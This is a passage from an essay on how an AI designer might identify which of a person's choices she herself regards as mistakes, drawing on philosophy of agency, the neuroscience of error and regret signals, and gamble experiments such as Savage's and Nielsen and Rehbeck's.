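
Watson's own solution abandons the hierarchy. He distinguishes what a person wants from what she values, meaning what she judges good or worth doing. Her valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, produce her judgments about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that move her to act. The two usually overlap, but a person can want something she does not value. Watson describes a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player gives the opponent's injury no value at all, rather than a small value that other considerations outweigh.

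This example is awkward for Armstrong's synthesis, which initially weights a preference by how strongly the person feels it. The synthesis would give the squash player's urge a large positive weight, which a meta-preference would then have to remove. In Watson's view, the urge is not evidence of what the player values.

Watson's account also fits the way people judge their own mistakes more naturally than Frankfurt's does. He argues that people usually first ask which action is most worth doing, and only then, if at all, which desire they want to act on. When the smoker says "I shouldn't have lit that", she is judging what she did. Her wish not to want cigarettes may follow from that judgment, in which case the judgment explains why she sides against the craving.

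Watson argues that a person's values have authority because she cannot reject them all at once, whereas a desire does not gain authority by being higher-order. She can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others she accepts, and without any standpoint she would no longer be an agent. So it makes no sense to demand that she justify her whole outlook from outside it.

That argument shows that she must have some standpoint, but not which one is hers. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would state in "a cool and non-self-deceptive moment". He needs this condition because a craving can temporarily affect her evaluations, so that after dinner she sincerely says the cigarette is worth it. He also warns that people may use the language of values, as in "divorce is wicked", to express attitudes they have absorbed from their surroundings but do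 not judge to be right. To use Watson's account, an observer would need to know which moments are cool and which convictions are merely absorbed. Preferring cool moments is itself a normative assumption, and a woman who is miserable every morning might reasonably object to it.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Watson later conceded that a person may freely do something she does not value as best. For example, the smoker might be entirely glad to stay at a party until three in the morning, even though she believes she ought to go to bed. If the observer counts every departure from her considered judgment as a mistake, he will count this one, though she does not see it as a mistake.

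### Policies that hold a life together

Michael Bratman looks for authority in the way people organise their lives over time. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from the observation that people reflect on their motives, make plans and see themselves as agents who persist. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), a person's standpoint includes her plans and general policies, among them policies about how much weight to give various considerations when she deliberates. The smoker might have a policy of giving no weight to an after-dinner craving. If she smokes anyway, she breaks a policy she still follows in the rest of her life.

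Unlike wishes, policies tie together a person's actions at different times. Bratman connects these ties with Lockean theories of personal identity, which hold that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time. The smoker's policy links the woman who threw away her lighter on Sunday with the woman at dinner on Tuesday, and her craving does not. The policy therefore has a claim to represent her that does not depend on its being a higher-order attitude. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, adds that higher-order policies have this role partly because rational demands such as consistency apply to them.

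Bratman adapts an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he thinks neither value outweighs the other. He decides to stay, then changes his mind and chooses to fight. Each choice follows from something he values, so he governs himself at each moment. Over time, however, he governs himself less fully than if he had kept to his first decision. Bratman also argues that some techniques of self-control are not self-government. Ulysses, for example, controls his later behaviour by having himself tied to the mast, but this prevents him from governing that behaviour himself.

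A bad policy can also give a person's life continuity. A man who has decided to smoke with every coffee has organised twenty years around that decision. Bratman accepts that keeping to a plan despite conclusive reasons to change it would be mere stubbornness, so continuity is not enough to give a policy authority, and someone has to judge the reasons. It can also be hard to tell whether a person still has a policy. If a woman who decided not to smoke lights a cigarette every evening, an observer has to decide whether she keeps breaking her policy or has quietly given it up. Her behaviour would be the same either way, so the observer still has to separate values from errors.

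### Desires that survive full acquaintance

David Lewis's proposal, from the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), improves the conditions under which a person makes the judgment. According to his summary of his paper, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, and the ideal conditions to be full imaginative acquaintance. A person who meets them knows the relevant facts and has imagined, as vividly and completely as possible, what it would be like for the thing to be real.

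The smoker would imagine the pleasure of the next cigarette, the coughing fits at sixty, the calm of no longer caring and the dullness of dinner without tobacco. Whatever she then wanted to want would be a value for her. It makes sense to stop at that point because imagining more would add nothing. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) gives ordinary examples of why changes in this direction look like progress. A thirsty man stops wanting to drink from a glass when he learns that it holds poison, and a spectator stops wanting to see a man hanged when he learns that the man is the defence attorney.

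Loeb's examples involve false beliefs about what is in the glass or who the man is. The smoker already knows what cigarettes do, so it is less clear that vividly imagining their effects would improve her judgment. An hour imagining a cancer ward might just frighten her. Murphy (1999) reports a deeper worry from David Sobel, who argues that the limitations removed by full-information accounts of well-being play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A woman who could fully imagine every possible life might not care about any of them the way she now cares about her own.

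Ideal conditions also don't explain why second-order desires should have final authority. Even after full acquaintance, the smoker might want to be rid of her craving and also want to stop policing herself. Both wishes would have passed the best available test, but Lewis's definition would count only the one about the craving.

### Mutual support and self-reference

All these proposals look for a special attitude at which justification can stop. Alternatively, judgments might support one another, with none at the top. The smoker's disapproval of cigarettes gets support from her love of running, her promise to her sister and her general dislike of dependence, and each of these gets support from the rest. Reflective equilibrium has this structure, and Ku suspects that human standards amount to it. The structure also fits Watson's point that people criticise some of their commitments by relying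 on others. But several sets of judgments may support themselves equally well. A contented smoker could love long dinners, admire risk-takers and dislike fussing over health, and his judgments would fit together as well as hers.

If judgments can set one another's weights, the calculation may cycle without settling. For example, suppose a person gives judgments of some type a weight x between 0 and 1, and one judgment of that type is "distrust judgments like this one". Read as an instruction, it replaces x with 1 − x, because the more she trusts it, the less she should. If x starts at 1, it becomes 0, then 1 again, and so on forever. If it starts at 0.7, it alternates between 0.7 and 0.3.

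A weight of 0.5 is consistent with the judgment, because applying the instruction to 0.5 gives 0.5 back. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Repeating the calculation from any other weight never reaches it, because each step moves the weight to the opposite side of 0.5 and leaves it just as far away.

Small changes in the rule change what repetition does:

| Rule for the new weight | Fixed points | What repetition does |
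|---|---|---|
| 1 − x | 0.5 | Alternates between two values, unless it starts at 0.5 |
| 1 − 0.8x | About 0.56 | Approaches 0.56 from every start |
| x | Every weight | Stays where it starts |
| 3x² − 2x³ | 0, 0.5 and 1 | Rises to 1 from above 0.5 and falls to 0 from below |

The rule 1 − 0.8x is a milder form of self-distrust. Starting from 1, it gives 0.2, 0.84, 0.33 and 0.74, each a fifth closer to the fixed point than the one before. By a general theorem, a rule that brings any two weights closer together by at least some fixed proportion has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the rule leads there from every starting weight.

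Under the last rule in the table, a judgment gains weight if the person already trusts it and loses weight if she does not. A starting weight of 0.6 rises to 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80 on its way to 1, while a starting weight of 0.4 falls towards 0. The weight converges under repetition here too, but its final value depends on how much the person trusted the judgment at the start.

A designer could make the self-distrusting judgment converge by moving only a quarter of the way towards the prescribed weight each time. The weight would then go from 1 to 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625, and so on towards 0.5. But the person did not ask for her weights to change this gradually, so the designer would be adding a rule of his own.

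The same possibilities arise when two judgments are about each other. In the morning the smoker thinks she should discount what she wants at night, and at night she thinks she should discount her morning resolutions. Suppose each judgment has weight 1 when nothing opposes it and loses c times the other's weight, with a floor at zero, where c measures how harshly each judgment discounts the other.

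If c is 0.5, both weights settle at two-thirds wherever they start. If c is 2, the outcome depends on the starting point. A smoker who begins with full trust in her morning judgments and none in her evening ones stays that way, and so does one who begins with the reverse. If she begins with full trust in both, both weights fall to zero. Neither judgment then reduces the other's weight, so both weights return to 1 and the cycle repeats. In rules of this type, where each judgment affects the others in proportion to its weight, the weights always converge to a single answer if the absolute values of the effects on each judgment add up to less than 1. Above that limit, the weights may still converge, but they may also cycle or depend on where they start.

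Mutual support among a person's judgments can settle her values when the judgments influence one another only moderately. If they strongly reject one another, she may have two stable outlooks, such as a smoker's and an abstainer's, with no mathematical reason to prefer either. Even when only one outlook is stable, it depends on how heavily each side discounts the other and on the designer's formula for combining the judgments.

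### Where Armstrong and Ku stop

Armstrong's ordering rule removes the loops by letting a meta-preference refer only to preferences below it. But the smoker's morning and evening judgments refer to each other, so the rule must drop one of the references. If the morning judgment ranks higher, it keeps its weight of 1, and with c at 2 the evening judgment falls to zero. If the evening judgment ranks higher, the reverse happens. The rule ends the regress only by stipulation, and in this case whoever chooses the ranking also chooses which of her two sides prevails.

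Watson's objection is a smaller problem for Armstrong than for Frankfurt, because Armstrong gives meta-preferences no automatic priority and treats them as more preferences competing with the rest. He still has to justify the one-way influence between levels. The smoker's disapproval can shrink her craving, but the pleasure she takes in smoking cannot shrink her disapproval unless she also has an opinion about that disapproval. A person who reflects a great deal on her desires therefore gives the procedure more judgments to use than someone who simply enjoys things.

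Ku allows a criterion to be tested against itself, which avoids an endless series of criteria. Self-approval is a weak test, though, as the third rule in the table illustrates. A judgment that endorses whatever weight it already has is consistent at every weight. Suppose the smoker's criterion is to count only what she approves of the next morning. It passes if she approves of it the next morning. But the criterion "count whatever I want most at the time" also passes if she wants to follow it at the time.

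Applying a criterion to itself can eliminate some candidates. If a person has a rule of ignoring any standard she merely absorbed from her parents, and she absorbed that rule the same way, then by that rule she should ignore it. But many incompatible criteria would pass this test, so choosing among them requires something else.

Ku answers by using the criteria that actually operate in the person's brain. But the craving operates there too, and after dinner it determines what she does. If being in control doesn't give the craving authority over her actions, Ku needs a reason why being in control gives her criteria authority over her values. The best reply is that this is what "ought" means. If asking what she ought to value is just asking what her own criteria recommend, there is no further question about whether those criteria have authority. That would end the regress, but only for designers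 who accept this theory of meaning.

### How much the regress refutes

Self-judgments need a normative assumption even though they come from the person herself, as the regress shows. The smoker's craving, her wish to be rid of it and her irritation with that wish all come from her. An observer who knew her thoughts at every level, and exactly how strong each one was, would still need a reason to let one overrule another.

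Every alternative faces the same demand. A designer who trusts the smoker's choices instead has to explain why the desire that wins on a given evening is authoritative. One who relies on doctors or on his own opinion has to explain why those judgments about her life count for more than her own. The regress gives no reason to prefer any of these sources, so the case for self-judgments has to rest on how they compare with the others in practice. Self-judgments do have one advantage, which is that the smoker can criticise and revise them by her own standards.

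Some philosophers would deny that the practice of judging one's own choices needs a justification as a whole. In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson argues this about attitudes such as resentment and moral disapproval. People can criticise particular instances of these attitudes, he argues, but the general framework comes with human society and requires no external support. He compares it to the habit of learning from experience, which nobody chose and nobody could give up. People's habit of judging their own choices may be similar. But Strawson's argument relies on people being unable to give up the framework, whereas the designer of an AI system could build one that ignores what people think of their own choices. The designer therefore needs a reason to take those judgments into account.

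His task is easier where the rival accounts agree. The table compares the smoker's cigarette with a case adapted from Watson. In that case, a man's upbringing has left him averse to divorce, although he sees no good reason to stay married. He wishes the aversion would keep him in the marriage, but he leaves his wife anyway.

| Source of authority | Was the cigarette a mistake? | Was leaving a mistake? |
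|---|---|---|
| Decisive second-order volition | Yes | Yes, if his wish is decisive |
| Considered values | Yes | No |
| Standing policies | Yes, if she still has the policy | Only if he still has a policy of staying |
| Desires under full acquaintance | Probably | Depends on what he would then want to want |
| Mutual support | Yes, if it fits her other judgments | Depends on his other judgments |

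The agreement about the cigarette is weaker evidence than it looks, since Frankfurt and Watson both had addicts in mind when they developed their accounts. Still, a designer could help the smoker quit without deciding which account is right, but would have to decide in order to advise the husband. Asking the husband more questions about what he wants would not settle which account is right.

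## Regret and error signals in the brain

Armstrong suggested looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body, and Ku's procedure would take a person's standards from a model of her brain. With either method, the observer would not have to rely on what the person chooses to tell him. The closest things neuroscientists can measure today are an electrical response to slips, the brain activity that accompanies regret, and signals of low confidence.

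### The electrical response to a slip

When people press the wrong button in a fast task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a sharp negative voltage over the front and middle of the head, called the error-related negativity (ERN). It peaks about 50 milliseconds after the press, well before the task gives any feedback. According to *Enhanced Performance Monitoring as a Transdiagnostic Risk Marker* (2025), the size of a person's ERN is a fairly stable trait, and measurements taken up to two years apart agree well.

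Researchers disagree about what the ERN reflects. *A network analysis of affective and motivational individual differences and error monitoring* (2024) describes several theories. In one, the ERN reflects a mismatch between the action a person intended and the one she carried out. In another, it reflects conflict between a right and a wrong response that are active at once. Others emphasise attention or the emotional importance of the error. In the experiments, the error is always a failure at the task the person is doing.

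Suppose the smoker fumbles her lighter. The mismatch theory predicts an ERN, because her thumb did something she did not intend. If she lights the cigarette smoothly, she has done what she intended at that moment, so the theory gives no reason to expect an ERN, even if she calls the cigarette a mistake ten minutes later. An observer who treated the ERN as a self-judgment would count the fumble as a mistake but miss that she wishes she didn't smoke.

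The ERN could still be informative if people who react strongly to slips in the laboratory are also better at keeping to their own goals. *The Error-Related Negativity Predicts Self-Control Failures in Daily Life* (Overmeyer, Berghäuser and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 131 people. It counted a self-control failure whenever someone acted on a desire that conflicted with one of their goals, which is close to a self-judged mistake. People with larger ERNs had fewer failures.

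Overmeyer, Kräplin and colleagues (2026), in *The association between the error-related negativity and self-control*, then studied 221 people, some of whom had been in the earlier sample. Participants did 640 trials in which they reported the direction of an arrow while the arrows around it often pointed the other way. For a week they also answered up to eight short questionnaires a day about their desires. A larger ERN went with better self-control only among people who scored low on both impulsivity and compulsivity. *Longitudinal evidence that Event Related Potential measures of self-regulation do not predict* (2022) found no link between such measures and how well people pursued their everyday goals. *Single‐Trial Relationships Between the Error‐Related Negativity, Pe, Error‐Related Pupillary Dilation Response* (2026) reports that researchers have struggled to link the size of the ERN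 consistently to accuracy or speed, even within a single laboratory task.

Obsessive-compulsive disorder makes it especially hard to treat a large ERN as a sign of firm personal standards. People with the disorder tend to have larger ERNs than other people, but also more trouble with self-control in daily life. Overmeyer and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the example of someone who repeatedly checks the stove to prevent a fire. Such a person may want to stop checking, and their strong response to errors may be part of why they continue.

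A slower voltage change, the error positivity, follows a few hundred milliseconds later, and many researchers link it to noticing an error. But *Right but Still Lousy* (2025) reports an error positivity after correct responses that led to an unfavourable outcome. The smoker's choice to use a nicotine patch was also correct but gave her a rash, so the error positivity could mislead an assistant just as her stated regret would.

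### Regret over the gamble not chosen

Regret seems a better candidate, because it is about a choice and people often express it when they judge themselves. The best-known experiment is by Camille, Coricelli and colleagues (2004), in *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*. The researchers compared 18 healthy people with five patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, and three who had damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

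On each trial, participants chose one of two wheels that could win or lose 50 or 200 French francs. Sometimes they saw only their own wheel's result, and sometimes they saw both. They then rated how they felt, from extremely sad to extremely happy. Healthy participants who lost 50 felt bad if the other wheel had won 200, and roughly neutral if it had lost 200. The five patients gave similar ratings whatever the other wheel's result. They did care about the money, since they were generally happier when they won than when they lost.

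The researchers also modelled how anticipated regret affected the choices. When one wheel carried 100 francs less potential regret than the other, healthy participants' odds of choosing it were about 2.2 times as high. The patients' odds were about 1.2 times as high, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. By the end, the healthy participants had won about 367 francs on average, and the patients had lost an average of 110.

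Regret measured in this way does not show whether a person decided badly. To make sure that people experienced enough regret, the researchers arranged the outcomes so that the wheel with the higher expected value won less often, on average, than the other one. A participant could therefore choose the better bet, lose, and regret it because the other wheel had paid more.

Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues (2005), in *Regret and its avoidance*, ran a similar game with 15 healthy people in a brain scanner. They defined regret as the result of the rejected gamble minus the result of the chosen one, so losing 50 when the other gamble won 200 counted as 250 units. Activity rose with regret in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Over the session, participants increasingly avoided gambles they might regret,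 and a similar pattern of activity appeared just before they chose.

Participants in that study rated their feelings in a practice session before the scan. The scanner data therefore show activity in which regions tracks the difference between two payoffs, and the researchers interpret that difference as regret because people usually feel regret when it is large. The smoker has no such payoffs to compare. She never learns how she would have felt without the cigarette, and an observer who wanted to calculate her regret would already need to know what each option was worth to her.

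Later work has also complicated the picture of which brain areas are involved in regret. In *What might have been?*, Levens, Larsen and colleagues (2014) gave an 84-trial gambling task to two groups of patients, each with damage to a different brain area. They expected both groups to be less sensitive to regret, but only one was.

| Study | Patients | Main area of damage | Did the forgone result affect their feelings? | Their choices |
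|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camille and colleagues | 5 | Lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex | No | Poor |
| Levens and colleagues | 7 | Lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex | Yes | Poor |
| Levens and colleagues | 6 | Outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex | No | Good |

Levens and colleagues note that nobody knew whether the damage in Camille's patients extended to the outer part, which might explain the conflict. The groups are small, and a few patients could change the results. But if the results hold, people can feel regret without choosing better, and can choose well without feeling regret. *Counterfactual Processing of Economic Action-Outcome Alternatives in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2014) offers similar evidence. Its 20 healthy participants avoided regret, as Camille's had, but among its patients, how strongly regret affected feelings was unrelated to how strongly it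 affected choices.

Regret also does not have one location in the brain. *Cerebellar damage impairs the self-rating of regret feeling in a gambling task* (2015) found that people with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, reported weaker regret. Findings about the striatum, a region involved in reward, conflict. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which regret went with more activity in one part of the striatum, while *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression* describes an experiment in which activity there was lower when the rejected gamble would have done better. The experiments may have compared different conditions, but a designer who wanted to detect regret from the striatum would not know whether to look for a rise or a fall in activity.

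*The Road Not Taken* (2012) reports something similar in rats. When a rat made an error and found no reward, activity in its orbitofrontal cortex briefly represented the place where the reward would have been. The paper interprets this as a basis for regret. Frankfurt would presumably call the rat a wanton, because it has no opinion about which of its desires should move it. If a rat can compare what it got with what it missed, then a person making the same comparison is not enough to show that they disown a desire.

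### Confidence and changes of mind

People may doubt a choice they have just made without being told it was wrong, and research on confidence studies this doubt. Davidson, Aiyer and Yeung (2025), in *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks*, tested whether the brain evaluates decisions even when people aren't asked to. They recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes while 21 people did two tasks. In the first, participants quickly decided which of two squares contained more dots, and the researchers did not mention confidence. In the second, they heard two tones, decided whether the second was higher or lower, and rated how sure they were. The researchers adjusted the difficulty of both tasks so that people got about 84% right.

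They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories, to tell wrong answers from right ones in the dot task, using brain activity from 250 to 350 milliseconds after the response. When applied to the tone task, the classifier distinguished right from wrong answers better than chance between about 460 and 625 milliseconds after the response. It also predicted people's confidence on trials where they thought they were right. This suggests that people evaluate their decisions automatically, and that the signal is not specific to one sense.

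The signal was modest, though. Participants in the tone task failed to notice 77% of their errors. The classifier succeeded mostly by recognising correct answers, and it never rated wrong answers as significantly more likely than not to be errors. Its output was linked to confidence mainly in people whose confidence was already a good guide to their accuracy, so it worked least well for those who most need an outside check on their judgment.

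A common theory of where confidence comes from is that the brain gathers evidence for each option until one reaches a threshold, and keeps gathering it after the choice. If the late evidence favours the other option, the person loses confidence or changes her mind. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (2025) tested this with recordings from inside the brains of patients with epilepsy while they made visual judgments. The theory fitted activity before the decision in an area involved in preparing movements, and activity after it in the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), a brain-imaging study, found that confidence in a first decision and later changes of mind involve the same part of the anterior cingulate cortex.

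The epilepsy recordings also linked the orbitofrontal cortex to doubt, and the gambling experiments link it to regret. The observer therefore could not tell regret from doubt by the location of the activity alone.

Low confidence marks uncertainty about whether an answer is right, but a smoker may often be quite sure, as she lights a cigarette, that she shouldn't. A measure of confidence in her own judgment would then be high at the moment of the mistake. She may also be unsure about choices she endorses, such as accepting a new job. To interpret a reading, the observer has to know which question she was answering, and "Should I want this?" is much harder to pin down than "Which square has more dots?"

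### Reading an unendorsed fear of flying

Armstrong's example of the person who wants to lose her fear of flying is a good test, because the fear alone doesn't show whether she endorses it. Suppose a woman and her colleague are equally afraid of flying, and both cancel a flight to a friend's wedding. She thinks her fear is foolish and would take a pill to remove it, while he thinks his is a reasonable response to being ten kilometres above the ground and would refuse the pill.

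If either of them clicks the wrong button while cancelling, an ERN should follow. When the wedding photographs arrive, both may compare the weekend they had with the one they missed and be unsure whether they were right to cancel. The experiments give no reason to expect these measurements to differ depending on whether the person endorses the fear, because none of them varied endorsement.

A better scanner might detect the thought "I wish I weren't afraid of this" in the woman but not in her colleague. This would be useful because the scanner would not depend on what either of them says. She may tell her boss that she loves flying, and her colleague may join in the jokes about nervous passengers. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerns only behaviour, would not apply to this evidence.

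The scan would not tell the observer which of her states counts as her verdict, because it would be the same whichever one he chose. She has a wish to be free of her fear of flying, a considered belief that the wedding was worth the flight and, after years of cancelled trips, a settled policy of going by train. She also has the fear itself, which includes a vivid sense that the plane is dangerous. Frankfurt's account favours the wish, Watson's favours the belief, and Bratman's may favour the policy, which would make the cancellation consistent with her standards. A designer who looked for the strongest evaluation would choose the fear.

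Suppose the scanner can distinguish ten states in her brain, and the designer labels each as approving of the fear, disapproving of it or neither. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to do this, and every one fits the recordings, so he needs more than the recordings to choose among them. He can rule out many by checking which labels predict her behavior, as Armstrong proposed for hunger. If one state regularly comes before she signs up for a course on overcoming fear, "disapproves of the fear" seems the right label, provided that people sign up for courses to get what they approve of. That is an assumption about her planner, and if her planner were anti-rational, the same evidence would support the opposite label. Ku's principle of charity is also an assumption about the planner.

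Researchers identified the ERN without first solving a philosophical problem, and perhaps they could identify endorsement in the same way. If psychologists agreed to define endorsement as, for example, a stable wish to be moved by a desire, finding that state would be ordinary science. But the definition would not explain why an assistant should help the woman act on the wish rather than the fear. Calling the state an endorsement, in the sense that matters for identifying mistakes, means giving it authority over other states. That authority comes from a normative assumption, not a measurement, even if most people would accept the assumption in this woman's case.

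### What a decoder for endorsement would need

A decoder is a program that predicts a person's mental state from brain recordings. Researchers train it on labelled examples. Davidson and colleagues could label their recordings without asking anybody, because a computer had stored the number of dots in each square. There is no comparable count for whether a person endorses her fear of flying, so those labels would have to come from people's reports, and any errors in the reports would affect the decoder.

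Researchers already collect similar data. *Real-Life Self-Control is Predicted by Parietal Activity During Preference Decision Making* (2021) used a phone questionnaire that asked participants eight times a day whether they had felt a desire in the past hour, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with a higher goal, and whether they had acted on it. Smoking was one of 19 categories. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026) analysed 13,190 such questionnaires. Participants judged that about 40% of their desires conflicted with a personal goal, and they acted on 56% of those.

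People can have a desire that conflicts with their goals without rejecting it. A smoker who accepts his morning cough would report that cigarettes conflict with his health, and say that he would smoke them anyway. The questionnaire would therefore need another question, such as "Would you rather not have had this desire?", and a decoder trained on the answers would learn whatever distinguishes the people who say yes. If some of them say yes only because respectable people are supposed to dislike smoking, the decoder would partly learn to detect embarrassment. With enough data, random errors in the answers tend to cancel out, but a bias that most people share does not.

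Researchers could instead create the state they want to detect. *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* (2026) looked for patterns of brain activity for negative emotion and for two ways of handling it, reappraisal (thinking about the situation differently) and acceptance (letting the feeling be). The researchers developed the patterns with 59 people, planned a separate test with 33 others, and examined whether the patterns carried over to earlier experiments with pictures and painful heat. A decoder for endorsement would need similar tests on new people and new situations. But acceptance in this sense is a way of coping with a feeling, and a person can do it without endorsing the feeling. The woman might accept her fear during take-off by breathing slowly and not fighting it, and still want to be rid of it.

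The training examples would also have to separate endorsement from everything that usually goes with it. If people mostly disown their strongest fears, a decoder could score well by measuring how afraid they are. The researchers would need people with equally strong fears who differ in whether they want to keep them, like the woman and her colleague. They would also need mild fears that people disown and strong ones that people endorse, such as the fear of touching a fire. Finally, they would have to decide how to process the recordings, and many different choices are defensible. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity* (Paul, Paping and Wacker, 2026) reviews the choices made in 202 ERN studies. For example, Davidson and colleagues measured each voltage against electrodes behind the ears, while Overmeyer and colleagues measured it against the average of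 all the electrodes in the cap.

Even a fairly accurate decoder would often be wrong about individual desires. Suppose people reject 40% of their desires, and the decoder correctly classifies 80% of those they reject and 80% of those they don't. Out of 1,000 desires, it would flag 320 of the 400 that people reject and 120 of the 600 that they don't. More than a quarter of its flags would be wrong, and an assistant that acted on every flag would regularly interfere with things its user was happy to want.

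The decoder is hardest to test when it disagrees with the person. Suppose the colleague says that his fear of flying is sensible, but the decoder classifies it as a fear he rejects. He may be hiding his embarrassment, he may be deceiving himself, or the decoder may be wrong. In the dot task, researchers could settle such a dispute by counting the dots. Here they could ask him again in private, or offer him a free course for overcoming the fear and see whether he takes it, but they would have to interpret his answer or choice too.

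Researchers can test one kind of disagreement between a decoder and a person's own account. They can ask volunteers to describe their fears falsely and check whether the decoder follows what the volunteers believe or what they say. Passing that test would show that the decoder can identify what people believe even when they lie, but not what to do when someone is sincere and his brain resembles the brains of people who disagree with him. If a designer always sides with the person, the decoder adds nothing once that person has given an opinion. It would then be useful mainly for choices the person never comments on, such as a smoker's call to her sister, where it could estimate what she would say if asked.

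## Experiments in which people judge their own choices

For decades, researchers have asked people whether they consider some of their own choices mistakes. Most of these studies use gambles for money, because a choice between gambles can conflict with a precise rule. In the fullest version of the experiment, a person accepts a rule, breaks it and then sees the conflict. She can change her choice, give up the rule, or leave both as they are. If she changes the choice, she has judged it an error by her own standards.

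### Savage corrects himself

The practice goes back to a lunch in Paris in May 1952, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. The statistician Leonard Savage had presented a set of axioms for rational choice at a conference on risk. Over lunch, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between two gambles and then between two others. The table shows the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, as Savage later viewed them.

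| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. Half a million dollars for certain seems too good to risk, but if the most likely result is nothing anyway, the bigger prize seems worth one more losing ticket.

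These two preferences conflict with Savage's own theory. Within each pair, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12–100, so those tickets shouldn't affect his choice. On the remaining tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. Let u stand for the value he places on a prize, with u(nothing) = 0. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that it is less, so no values for the prizes can satisfy both preferences.

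After looking at the tickets this way, Savage switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answers. He could have restored consistency just as well by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable and needed no correction.

In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They had 29 people choose between similar gambles, gave them written arguments about their choices, and let them choose again. Few changed their minds, and breaking the rule remained the most common pattern. Economists have since repeated the test with 147 people and real payments instead of hypothetical ones. The argument for Savage's rule persuaded 53% of those who had broken it, and the argument for Allais's view persuaded 36% of those who had kept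 it. The overall share who broke the rule hardly changed. A designer who showed people only one of the two arguments would have found many mistakes, but which choices he counted as mistakes would have depended on the argument he showed.

### Accepting a rule before breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid this problem by confronting people with their own principles instead of an expert's argument. They count breaking a rule as a mistake if the person would stop breaking it once she understood the rule and what it implied for her choices. Under this definition, the rule can instead be the mistake if she gives it up and keeps her choices.

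The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first looked at eighteen rules, illustrated with coloured circles that each stood for an unspecified gamble. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. Transitivity, for example, would choose A over C for anyone who had chosen A over B and B over C. These decisions could affect what participants earned, so they had a reason not to accept a rule just to be polite.

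Six of the rules were standard axioms, and six were their opposites, such as "if you pick A over B and B over C, you get C over A". Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposites to test whether people would accept any rule an experimenter showed them. The other six were meaningless and made the connection between the axioms and their opposites harder to notice.

Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people had often broken the axioms on them in earlier experiments. Whenever a participant broke a rule she had accepted, a screen showed the rule next to the choices that broke it. Neutral wording told her only that the rule would have led to different choices. She could change any of the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do nothing.

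About 85% of participants accepted each axiom, and only about 10% accepted its opposite. Accepting an axiom did not help people follow it. People broke an axiom 30% of the time if they had accepted it and 24% of the time if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows what people did with the 468 conflicts between an accepted axiom and their choices. The percentages do not add up to 100 because a few people changed both their choices and their view of the axiom, or changed their choices and still broke the axiom.

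| Axiom | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choosing the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Keeping one's choice when an option one rejected disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Choosing A over C after choosing A over B and B over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Keeping one's choice when a part common to both gambles changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
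| Independence | Keeping one's choice when both gambles are mixed with the same third gamble | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Taking the gamble with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

People who settled a conflict between a rule and their choices therefore usually kept the rule. When they changed only one of the two, they changed their choices in 79% of cases. For the opposites of the axioms, the figure was 36%, so people did not simply obey whatever rule they had accepted earlier. Participants who had accepted both an axiom and its opposite also saw those two rules side by side. Of those who then dropped only one, 89% dropped the opposite.

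The overall figure of 47% is weak evidence of how often people's choices are mistakes in ordinary life. Dominance accounts for 41% of the conflicts, partly because the experiment included four questions about it and one about branch independence. Excluding the dominance conflicts, people changed their choices in about 59% of cases. Nielsen and Rehbeck chose the questions to produce violations, and warn against concluding that violations of these axioms are generally mistakes.

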